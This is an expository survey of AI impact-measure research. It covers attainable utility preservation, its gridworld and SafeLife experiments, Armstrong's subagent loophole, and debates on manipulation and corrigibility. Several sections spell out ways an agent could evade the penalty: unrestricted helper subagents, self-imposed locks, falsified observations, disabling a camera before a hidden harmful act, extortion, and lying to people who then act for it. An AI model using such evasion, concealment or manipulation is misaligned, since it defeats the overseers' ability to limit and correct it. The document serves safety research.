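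Turner considered measuring what humanity can achieve, but thought this too complicated and used the agent's own abilities as a proxy. This makes the measure much easier to compute. It also means that a change in people's abilities counts only if it also affects the agent's.

### The penalty and a worked example

The method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards that the agent doesn't pursue, and penalises the agent when its ability to obtain them changes. Turner compared this ability to how much money a person could earn within a year if they tried, as opposed to how much they have now.

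For an auxiliary reward Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined

penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary rewards, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

scale(s) = the sum, over all auxiliary rewards, of Qᵢ(s, nothing)

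total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The comparison with doing nothing at each step is called the stepwise inaction baseline. The penalty is divided by the scale because rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so their ratio stays the same.

Suppose an AI earns 1 point for repairing a town's water pump. It also has two auxiliary rewards, one for delivering parcels and one for mending street lamps. If it does nothing, it could attain 60 on parcels and 40 on lamps, so the scale is 60 + 40 = 100. The weight λ is 1.

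| Action | Attainable on parcels | Attainable on lamps | Scaled penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the pump with spare parts | 60 | 38 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Repair it with parts from the delivery van | 20 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Repair it after copying the keys to every depot | 90 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The AI loses points for dismantling the van because it can no longer deliver many parcels. It loses even more for copying the keys, although this damages nothing, because it could now do far more of both jobs. A loss on one auxiliary reward can't cancel out a gain on another, because the formula adds the absolute values of the changes.

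### Why the method should be harder to game

Turner's main argument is that the penalty discourages an agent from gaining power. Money, access and computing resources help with almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them becomes better able to obtain nearly every auxiliary reward and is penalised for the increase. Escaping shutdown also counts as a large gain, because an agent that is switched off can't obtain anything.

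Offsetting after the fact brings no benefit either, because the method uses the stepwise baseline and later actions never refund earlier penalties.

The method also spares designers from listing what matters. Turner expected a random set of goals to be enough, because using up resources makes most goals harder and gaining power makes most of them easier. He proved that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other goal. But the proof covers all computable goals, and designers can use only a sample, which may not include that other goal. The proof also doesn't establish how large the change will be.

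### Turner's requirements and the tricks he expected

Turner drew up sixteen requirements for an impact measure, and several of them deal directly with gaming. The measure should not encourage offsetting. It should give the agent no incentive to circumvent it, to restrain other people, or to use them to avoid the penalty. The penalty for building a high-impact successor should be as large as the penalty for being a high-impact agent. Confidence in the measure should not depend on having thought of every way it could fail.

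Turner ticked all sixteen requirements for his own method, although a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed that a penalty could meet nearly every requirement and still make the AI useless. If the task is worth at most 1 point, for example, a penalty of 2 for doing anything at all would do this. Turner replied that Shah's penalty did not meet all the requirements, but in 2020 he withdrew his endorsement of the list as a way to grade impact measures.

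*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways to game the penalty. An agent could build a device that feeds it whatever observations keep its attainable rewards constant, and then pursue its task without restraint. It could delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers, or arrange in advance for something to cancel a later effect. It could also hide its plans from people or limit their reactions. Turner added that there were probably more.

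As a defence, he proposed checking whether each action helps with the task. A device that falsifies the agent's observations doesn't help repair the pump, so the designers could penalise any action that doesn't make the task more achievable than doing nothing would. This works best if actions are small, because a large one, such as "go to the depot and come back", could include a trick along with some useful work. One critic noted that if this check excluded every trick, it would provide most of the safety and the impact penalty very little.

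The same critic found that the penalty depends on how designers divide behaviour into actions. If one action lowers attainable reward by 30 and the next raises it by 30, the agent is penalised for a change of 60. If the designers treat both as a single action, there is no penalty. Turner thought real actions would be small enough to avoid this. The critic accepted that small actions would solve the problem, but saw the need for them as evidence of a gap in the argument for the method, which had left out the size of actions.

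### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. Three were much like the box, off switch and vase tests of Krakovna and colleagues, with a crate in place of the box. In the other two, the agent had to reach a goal without bumping into a person or without stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The agent received 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden score deducted 2 points if it caused the side effect.

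The agent had 30 auxiliary rewards by default, each assigning random values between 0 and 1 to the states of the gridworld. It learned how well it could pursue them over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. In the full version of the method, the agent then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings. Turner and colleagues compared this version with others that each changed one design choice.

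| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No forecasts of later steps | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Only losses penalised | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
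| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version without forecasts disabled the off switch because it looked only one step ahead when comparing disabling the switch with waiting. Suppose the single auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent is running, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. An agent that disables the switch now can attain 250 points. An agent that waits one step can attain 249, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference, which is only 1. The full method forecasts what happens if the agent keeps waiting. Because the agent is shut down in that forecast, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 250.

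Relative reachability did worse than the full method, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests too if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring attainable utility. The stronger evidence for attainable utility is that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. If the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, the designers would have needed an enormous number of rewards before one happened to concern the crate.

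The tests also exposed a problem with the penalty's scaling, which can stop the agent from finishing even a harmless task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1. The agent's total for finishing is then 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight, or 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. If the weight is above 1, the total is negative and the agent never finishes.

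### The SafeLife experiments

Gridworlds with a few dozen states are a weak test of a method meant for capable AI. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which coloured cells live, die and spread according to rules based on Conway's Game of Life. A small disturbance can change patterns chaotically, and the game has billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that attainable utility and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could use them in environments like this.

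*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. It earned nothing for green cells, and damage to them counted as the side effect. The hidden score was the distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and the green cells as they would have been without the agent. This distance from the inaction baseline was used to judge the agent, not to penalise it.

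The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this meaningless reward it could obtain from different situations. It then trained on the real task for another 3.9 million steps, while the weight of the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The two harder tasks used a different schedule.

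Turner and colleagues compared the results with those of the same training algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

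An agent with a simple penalty on the difference between the current state and the starting state caused less damage than the attainable utility agent in two of the tasks, but always earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about erratically and usually earned nothing.

Surprisingly, one arbitrary reward was enough. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to pursue many different rewards, so measuring its ability to pursue almost any one of them would reveal the damage. If so, adding auxiliary rewards should have helped, as it had in the gridworlds, but the method did worse with four or eight. They had no firm explanation for this. They also speculated that the penalty might help the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher task rewards but has little to do with caution.

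In a wider set of trials on the easiest task, even the worst settings caused less damage than training without a penalty. Side effects tended to increase as the number of different training levels grew. If the penalty's weight was too high, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tested most agents on their training levels, and the results varied between sets of levels.

These results are good evidence that the method reduces accidental damage, but much weaker evidence about gaming. The agents were not capable enough to look for the tricks Turner had listed, and SafeLife contains no people to deceive or persuade.

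### Whether the penalty would stop an agent from extorting people

In 2018, a critic of Turner's requirements asked whether an AI might cause extreme suffering as part of an extortion scheme. Turner thought this unlikely because the penalty limits how much the agent attempts and gives it a strong reason not to change the chance that people will shut it down. An extortionist has to reveal itself to its victims, who would then want to shut it down.

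The critic replied that causing suffering might take very little physical effort, and for some goals extortion could be the plan with the lowest impact. The AI might threaten a different group of people and force them to keep the threat secret from anyone able to turn it off. Or it might force its operators to leave it running until they would have turned it off anyway.

Turner answered that the second threat would not be credible. The penalty for each action is calculated as if the agent then stopped acting, so the operators would have a chance to respond in the forecast. If the extortion gained the agent any power, the agent would be penalised for that too. But he conceded that the measure was not mainly meant to prevent temporary harms. The critic thought it should be, since people usually discuss impact measures as a way to avoid harmful side effects, and these include temporary harms.

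Turner's answer works against an agent that uses threats to gain general power. It is weaker against the secret threat to a third party, because it relies on the operators finding out.

### Manipulation that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged

Turner and his critic did not settle how the penalty applies to manipulation in general. The formula suggests that influence over people adds to the penalty only if it changes what the agent itself could attain, but none of the experiments tested this inference.

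With auxiliary rewards for parcels and lamps, the method does remove the AI's incentive to keep residents complaining after it has repaired the pump, because the number of complaints doesn't affect the penalty.

However, suppose the task is to reduce complaints. Repairing the pump uses spare parts and scores 0.98. Convincing residents that the noise is good for them uses no parts, doesn't change the AI's ability to deliver parcels and mend lamps, and scores the full 1. The penalty therefore favours a narrow deception that serves only the current task over the repair. It does discourage broader influence. If the AI won the residents' complete trust, so that they would also carry its parcels and mend its lamps, its attainable rewards might rise from 60 and 40 to 80 and 60, and the penalty would be 0.4.

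The critic who raised the problem of action size had made a similar argument about trust. An agent that wins an operator's general trust could use it for many goals, and would be penalised for that. An agent that only persuades the operator to run one particular program might not be, because the persuasion has no other use. Turner doubted that trust could be limited to one purpose, and thought that even if it could, taking over the world would make the agent safer and so raise the rewards it could attain. The critic replied that the program could be designed to keep those rewards constant, which would make it a subagent.

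The incentive not to affect the chance of shutdown can also encourage concealment. Turner expected that an agent would do small bad things only if it was "practically sure we won't find out". Suppose an agent could attain a reward of 100 if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off, so its expected attainable reward is 90. If they discovered a harmful act, the chance would rise to 60% and the expected reward would fall to 40. An agent that commits the act and then hides the evidence is penalised twice for a change of 50, first when the expected reward falls and again when it recovers, but it avoids both penalties if it disables the camera first and then commits the act unseen. Checking whether each action helps with the task might catch the disabled camera, but not if the agent could block the camera by parking its van somewhere that is also convenient for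 the task.

Designers could add an auxiliary reward that depends on what residents believe. But an honest explanation changes beliefs too, and the formula can't distinguish it from a lie.

### Reasons for pessimism and the replies

In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a research grant for Turner, but wrote that he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner responded by asking other researchers for their best reasons for pessimism. One respondent in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* compared low impact to politeness, such as walking in a way that doesn't startle birds. The respondent thought that somebody who had already solved alignment would probably use an impact measure to implement the solution, but that solving impact separately didn't bring alignment any closer.

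Christiano objected that the most likely disaster does not involve one AI having an unexpectedly large effect. He expected increasingly powerful AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people depended on AI and no longer chose where they were going. They would want AI to help them negotiate, improve institutions and manage new technology, and he couldn't see why the bad outcomes would involve more impact than the intended ones. Turner replied that limiting each agent's impact would slow this process, and that low-impact AIs might be able to answer technical questions that helped researchers solve the rest of the problem. This reply is plausible only if most developers accept the limit.

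Turner himself doubted that they would. His reasons for pessimism included the extra burden of a penalty and the pressure on competing developers to cut corners. If people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first developer to allow too much impact, or to drop the measure, could cause the catastrophe that everyone else had avoided. His original proposal also relied on designers loosening the limit step by step until the AI became useful, and the researcher Abram Demski had warned him that people would be tempted to keep loosening it.

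Krakovna was more concerned about what the penalty would measure. She expected random goals in the real world to depend mostly on things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Turner answered that the goals in his method applied to the agent's observations, not to the state of the world, and that they really detected changes in power. Krakovna found several of his explanations too vague to assess. Shah expected any measure that did without human values to involve a strong trade-off between safety and usefulness.

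In 2020 Turner proposed replacing the random goals with the agent's own reward, so that the agent would do its task without becoming better able to do it. He thought this would make the penalty harder to evade with false observations. Shah asked what such a rule would permit. If the task is to make paperclips, it is unclear whether the agent may repair a machine, find better steel or spread propaganda that makes people hand over their paperclips. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The rule would penalise it for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for accidentally releasing a virus that killed everyone. Turner agreed that his equations did not work as well as he wanted, but still thought the idea behind them was sound.

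That year he also wrote that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research more for clarifying what power is and why agents seek it. He later added a warning that the work had treated reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which he had come to see as a serious misconception about how training works.

Turner began his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by conceding that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent AI with human interests. He presented attainable utility preservation as a way to limit an AI's impact without fully solving this problem, and supported it with results from the gridworlds and SafeLife. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a penalty of the same form to language-model agents. They replaced attainable rewards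 with scores from a group of overseers and automatically adjusted the penalty's weight based on how often harm occurred.

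## Evading the penalty through subagents and self-imposed limits, 2020

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changes in what the agent itself could achieve. In February 2020 Armstrong pointed out that this penalty leaves out what a subagent could achieve. An agent can build a subagent, keep its own abilities unchanged, and let the subagent do the task with few restrictions. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, his post, works through the argument in a gridworld.

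The agent is a robot that can move one square per turn, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. The task reward gives 1 point when a robot first presses a blue button. A red button is used only to define the penalty. An auxiliary reward gives 1 point when any robot first presses it, and the penalty depends on how much of that reward the agent could attain if it tried. The red button stands for whatever power the designers don't want the agent to gain. Next to the agent are three loose parts that it can assemble into a second robot.

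With a discount of 0.9 per turn and the red button eight steps away, the agent's attainable value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

### Doing nothing for ever

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing that turn. Assembling the helper doesn't move the agent, so the agent is eight steps from the red button whether it adds a part or pauses. Its attainable value is 0.43 in both cases, so the penalty is zero.

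Switching the helper on is riskier, because it might block the agent's way or press the red button first, and either would change the agent's attainable value from 0.43. The agent therefore programs the helper before switching it on. If the agent heads for the red button, the helper must help or hinder it just enough to keep that value at 0.43. Otherwise the helper may do anything, and since the agent never heads for the red button, the helper is never restricted.

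From then on the agent does nothing. Its action each turn matches the baseline of doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong showed that a better deviation measure would not help. In a world without randomness, the trick works even against his own long list of variables, because the helper's effects appear in both of the worlds the agent compares.

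An earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), shows how much power the helper can gain. A long corridor has alcoves every three squares, and any robot that enters one can teleport from then on. Nobody can reach the red button on foot, so the agent's ability to press it depends on its distance from the nearest alcove. Under a heavy penalty, an agent without a helper zigzags down the corridor, always two steps from an alcove, until it reaches the blue button, which is what the designers wanted. But if the walk takes three turns longer than building a helper, the agent does better by building one and standing still. The helper walks into the nearest alcove and teleports to the blue button. If the agent has to be there to earn the reward, the helper can carry the agent there.

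### What rollouts change

Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts was not worth analysing, since it misses every delayed effect, whether or not there is a helper. With inaction rollouts, the agent compares two forecasts of many turns of inaction, one after building the helper and one without building it. If the helper presses the red button in the first forecast, the button's reward is gone, so the agent's attainable value falls from 0.43 to 0, and the agent is penalized for that difference when it builds the helper.

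The agent could still evade the penalty if the forecast were based on actions other than the ones it planned to take. It could program the helper to respect the penalty while the agent behaved as forecast, and to act without restriction otherwise. Ordinary rollouts prevent this because they are forecasts of inaction, which is what the agent has planned. In the first version of Armstrong's post, the agent avoided this obstacle by spinning on the spot as a signal to the helper. Armstrong corrected the post after a commenter noticed that the spin would be penalized, since the helper acts without restriction in the forecast that follows a spin but not in the one that follows waiting.

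He and Krakovna agreed that rollouts in effect replace the stepwise baseline with an ordinary inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the helper. The helper therefore has to respect some limits, which that inaction baseline determines.

### The numbers under the inaction baseline

In the baseline world the agent has stood still from the start, so its attainable value stays at 0.43. Armstrong first considered penalizing only gains in this value. An agent standing next to the red button can press it on the next turn, so its attainable value is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47 before weighting.

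The short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one. A long, winding corridor keeps the agent at least eight steps from the red button but takes 28 turns. It ends at a one-way door, so the agent can't turn back towards the red button after going through. A helper can take the short corridor in 9 turns. The table is based on the agent needing 5 turns to build the helper.

| Plan | Turns to reach the blue button | Task reward | Penalty beside the red button |
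|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the short corridor | About 9 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Agent takes the long corridor | 28 | 0.05 | None, since it never goes there |
| Agent builds a helper, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

If the weight is high enough to rule out the first plan, the agent gains by building a helper whenever this takes fewer than 19 turns. Without the one-way door, the incentive is even stronger, because the last squares before the blue button then count as close to the red one. The agent therefore incurs a penalty whichever corridor it takes, and can avoid it only by building a helper.

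The helper can stand beside the red button without a penalty because the formula measures what the agent could do, and the agent is still eight steps away. This works only if the agent can't command the helper. If it could shout "go south" and the helper obeyed, the agent could have the button pressed in one turn, and its attainable value would rise to 0.9. The penalty therefore favours a helper that ignores the agent's orders, which is probably more dangerous than an obedient one.

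The penalty can still constrain the helper's route. If the short corridor ran across the red button, the agent could collect the button's reward by waiting for the helper to step on it. As the helper approached, the agent's attainable value would rise towards 1, increasing the penalty. To avoid this, the helper would have to take a longer route.

Now suppose the red button gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The helper can cross it without penalty by staying for two turns. The agent can't, because its attainable value is calculated as if it would do whatever earns the reward, which here means staying for one turn. So the agent must not even become able to earn the reward, while the helper only has to avoid earning it. In the teleporter example, a helper under this weaker limit still can't press the red button, but it can learn to teleport. Similarly, a penalty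 meant to keep an AI from gaining the ability to shut down a power grid would let its helper gain that ability, provided the helper didn't use it.

### Why a penalty on lost ability survives

A penalty on losses is much harder to evade. In Armstrong's example for this case, the red button is 15 steps away, so the agent's attainable value is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The parts for the helper include no legs, so the agent has to give up its own. If the helper then acts independently and doesn't press the red button, the agent can no longer get the button pressed, and the penalty is 0.21. If the helper presses it, the button's one reward is gone, and the agent incurs the same penalty from then on.

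The agent can avoid this only by building a helper that obeys it. It can then send the helper past the red button to the blue one, because it could have ordered the helper to press the red one instead. The penalty still works in this case, since the agent has kept the ability the penalty was meant to preserve.

Armstrong summed up his results in tables, combined here. The stepwise column assumes no rollouts.

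| What the penalty covers | Example | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world | Long list of variables | Helper evades it | Penalty holds |
| Losses in the agent's own ability | Relative reachability | Helper evades it | Penalty holds |
| Gains in the agent's own ability | Attainable utility | Helper evades it | Helper mostly evades it |

Attainable utility penalises losses as well as gains, so a helper must neither raise nor lower the agent's attainable value. Armstrong returned to the example of the red button eight steps away and supposed that the agent gives the helper the only pair of legs. The helper stays within eight steps of the button and will press it if ordered, but always takes exactly eight turns to do so, which keeps the agent's attainable value at 0.43. He compared this to keeping little cash in his pocket while carrying a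 bank card, so that he could always withdraw more.

He thought the results were worse for attainable utility than for relative reachability. A helper largely defeats the purpose of attainable utility, which is to stop an agent from gaining power, but not that of relative reachability, which is to keep many states within reach. Naiff and Goel reached the same conclusion in their review.

However, relative reachability penalizes only losses in what the agent itself can reach. Suppose a helper locks everyone out of the town hall but would unlock it if the agent asked. The agent can still reach a world where the town hall is open, so the penalty is small even though the townspeople can't get in.

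### Evasion without a helper

A helper is the clearest case of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future choices. If the agent in Armstrong's gridworld disables its ability to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button. It never becomes able to press the button, so a penalty on gains never applies. Armstrong compared this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

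If the penalty also counts losses, disabling the steering completely would add 0.43 to it. But the agent could instead fit a lock that takes time to open. If the lock takes seven turns to open when the agent is one step from the red button, and four turns when it is four steps away, the agent always needs eight turns to press the button, so its attainable value stays at 0.43 as it passes the button.

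Turner described a similar trick. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for staying switched on. The agent builds a machine that watches the agent and restrains it if it starts to pursue that reward. The agent can then gain a great deal of power for its real task, while its measured ability to stay switched on remains the same.

The designers might try to add the helper's abilities to the penalty, but the helper need not be a robot that can make choices. Armstrong replaced the robot with a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, because its momentum determines where it will go. He doubted that a robot was any different if a fixed program determined its path.

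### Whether building the helper would carry a penalty

Krakovna did not think that an agent with rollouts could build a helper with so little penalty. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, she argued that the agent escapes the penalty only if the helper achieves none of the auxiliary rewards, and that designers can choose rewards a helper is bound to achieve. One example is a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the agent built the helper. The agent is penalized because the world is forecast to stay in that state forever without the helper, but to leave it at least once with the helper.

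Armstrong objected that this required a way to recognise a subagent, which he thought was probably impossible. Krakovna answered that the designers would only need to recognise the starting state. She was right about that, but her example depends on the world not changing when the agent does nothing. If there is a ticking clock, the state changes every second with or without a subagent. The agent then gets the reward in both forecasts, so the difference between them disappears.

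Armstrong also objected that an agent might build a helper even if doing so were penalised. Any penalty weight that lets the agent do useful work allows some penalty, so the agent will build a helper if that incurs a smaller penalty than doing the task itself. A capable helper can also adjust the agent's prospects much more precisely than ordinary actions can. Krakovna accepted that the comparison between the two penalties mattered, and she saw another reason to build a helper. A stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise a driver for every turn of the wheel on a winding road, and an agent that hands over to a helper no longer incurs those penalties.

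Armstrong also conceded that outside a gridworld the agent would face many constraints at once, especially with a large set of auxiliary rewards. For example, building a helper uses resources, which the helper would then have to make up for. He still expected a superintelligent agent to find a way around the penalty, since he had found several himself and the agent would have far more actions to choose from.

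His better argument was a more general version of the trick. The helper knows the agent's plan and dismantles itself if the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary reward. Whichever reward the agent pursues, it can then attain roughly what it could have without a helper. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the helper doesn't have to balance them all at once, because the agent would be pursuing only one.

A commenter said this was circular, because the helper's behaviour depends on which action is best for the agent, and the best action depends on how the helper will behave. Armstrong replied that a simple rule avoids the problem. If the helper gets out of the way whenever the agent moves towards the red button, then moving towards the button is clearly the best way to press it, and the helper doesn't need to work out the agent's intentions.

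Flo, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, objected that if the helper is going to weaken the agent to keep its attainable rewards down, building the helper should itself incur a large penalty, unless the damage is reversible. Armstrong replied that the helper need not be constrained beyond its first action. That holds for a stepwise baseline that looks one turn ahead, but Flo's point seems correct with rollouts.

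Turner proposed using the task reward as the only auxiliary reward, partly to close this loophole. He reasoned that a helper could then keep the penalty at zero only by limiting the agent's ability to do its task. Armstrong replied that the helper could cripple the agent, so that nothing the agent did made any difference, and then do the task in the agent's place.

Under this rule, the agent can even build the helper without incurring a penalty. Suppose building it takes ten turns. If the agent finishes on time, the helper is programmed to restrain the agent for one turn and start the task on turn 12. If the agent pauses once and finishes on turn 11, the helper starts immediately, which is also turn 12. The agent's prospects are the same whether it builds or pauses, so there is no penalty. Turner had seen other objections to his method turn out to be fixable, but he came to think it somewhat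 more likely than not that this one had no clean solution.

After these exchanges, Armstrong's argument remains a fairly strong objection to relying on the formula with a very capable agent. It is much weaker as a prediction about any particular system, because his examples are small, static worlds in which the agent knows exactly what its helper will do.

### Designs that make building a subagent a special action

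Some later proposals deal with subagents by rule instead of relying on the penalty to discourage them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for an agent, from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact as measured by a version of attainable utility, and doing the task. Creating a subagent is a separate action called "spawn", and every subagent made this way inherits the same five goals.

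*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead penalises an agent for creating other agents that would resist correction, or that would themselves create agents that resist it. It also lets the agent reject updates to its subagents, so it loses nothing by making them correctable.

Both approaches prevent an agent from openly making an unrestricted copy of itself. But they only work if the designers can tell when the agent has made another agent, and Armstrong's boulder is not an agent. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) described the mathematics of safe subagent creation as largely open. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) noted that an agent could call copies of itself through an ordinary software interface or train another model, and that methods for detecting this were lacking.

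Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a helper like Armstrong's, which behaves well until a certain condition holds, could pass such a check if the condition arose only later.

### Whether a persuaded person could be the helper

A commenter on Armstrong's post said the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish between people and subagents. Armstrong's examples involve only robots, but the formula seems to imply that a person could also serve as the helper. This is an inference, not an experimental result.

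In the pump example, suppose the AI convinces the mayor that the pump is poisoning the water, and the mayor has it demolished. The demolition doesn't affect the auxiliary rewards for parcels and lamps, so the penalty is zero even with rollouts. A penalty that compares a list of variables to the inaction baseline would count the demolition if the list included the pump.

As with the robot, the AI does best if it can't command its helper, because general influence over the mayor would add to the penalty. But a person is in some ways a worse helper than a robot. The AI can't program the mayor to keep 30 auxiliary rewards constant, and the more rewards there are, the more likely the demolition is to affect one of them. The mayor might also discover the lie and have the AI switched off. On the other hand, the AI doesn't have to build a helper.

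The designers could try to penalise the AI for what other people become able to do. The commenter considered changing the formula this way but saw that it would give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. To avoid this, the formula would have to separate what people do because of the AI from what they do on their own. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age, among other things. Turner called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. He may be right about robots, but few people would object to the same demolition if the pump really had been poisoning the water.

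## Why manipulation resists definition, 2018 to 2026

If a persuaded person can serve as an AI's helper, as the mayor did by demolishing the pump, designers need a penalty that treats a lie differently from an honest warning. They can either leave people's beliefs and desires out of the deviation measure, count every change in them, or count every change except those that legitimate influence produces.

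Suppose the town pump really is contaminating the water, and an AI will earn 100 points if the residents vote to replace it. The vote will pass if 200 residents change their minds. The AI can show them real test results, which take 5 points' worth of work to produce, or invent a frightening story, which takes none. If the measure counts beliefs, the AI loses 1 point for each resident whose opinion differs from the forecast.

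| What the measure counts | Genuine results | Invented story | Saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| All changes in belief | −105 | −100 | 0 |
| All changes except those caused by honest information | 95 | −100 | 0 |

A measure that ignores beliefs lets the AI invent the story, and would also let it edit its programmers' minds. If the measure counts all changes, the AI says nothing and the residents keep drinking the water. Lowering the weight to 0.4 points per resident gets the AI to speak, but it chooses the invented story, which scores 20, over the genuine results, which score 15.

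The last rule gives the right answer only because the example specifies which of the two messages is honest. Most influence is harder to classify. The AI could show real results from the worst week of the year, or put a photograph of a sick child beside an accurate chart, and someone would have to decide whether either was legitimate.

In 2024 the researcher Max Harms suggested counting all changes in what people value, as a stopgap, because he had no formal way to separate good counsel from manipulation. He admitted this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, because plain facts can also change what a person wants.

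### Forbidden techniques and gentle persuasion

Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) discusses what legitimate influence would have to mean. He roughly described corrigibility as being helpful to users while keeping them in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew just by putting flattering pictures of him on top. A fair valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose relevant pictures.

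Armstrong then made the case harder. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him, or may even manipulate him if nothing else would bring out the truth. If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but remembers his prime wrongly, the valet has to choose which version of him to obey. And if the billionaire wants to learn what makes a good charity, the valet can hardly avoid shaping his values, because low administrative costs, animal welfare and moving stories would all fit his vague ideas about charity.

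Armstrong thought an AI could probably learn from examples to avoid plainly wrong techniques, such as threats, tricks, emotional abuse and slanted information. But he considered this pointless if the AI could bring a person to the same conclusion by permitted means. If an AI can convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, no list of forbidden techniques will be complete.

The alternative is to judge influence by its results, comparing what a person has come to believe or value with what they ideally should. This requires the AI to know the person's true values, or at least a range of acceptable ones. Armstrong concluded that an AI that knew this would already have done most of the work of learning human values, and might as well pursue those values directly.

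Christiano replied that designers don't have to choose between surface behaviour and long-term results, because they can ask what the AI is trying to do. He would not want an AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. If the AI admitted this purpose when asked, he would tell it to stop. If it gave a misleading answer, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless it built up an elaborate set of lies. He thought there were no unclear cases between an AI that behaves well under such questioning and one that builds up such lies.

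Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter described an AI that discusses a moral question with no hidden purpose, but gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and presents them so clearly that they become very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, get truthful answers and still end up with a mistaken value. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted the AI to change its users' values only in the ways they wanted, so that they would be no worse off than if they had reflected in the ordinary way. He added that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and the decline of religion may have changed people's values without their endorsement more than AI will.

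A further reply applied the test of motive to the lesson about charities. On this test, the AI is manipulating the billionaire if it steers him towards administrative costs because they are easy for it to evaluate, but not if it does so because it has noticed how frugal he is. The commenter conceded that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation, but thought the problem looked tractable.

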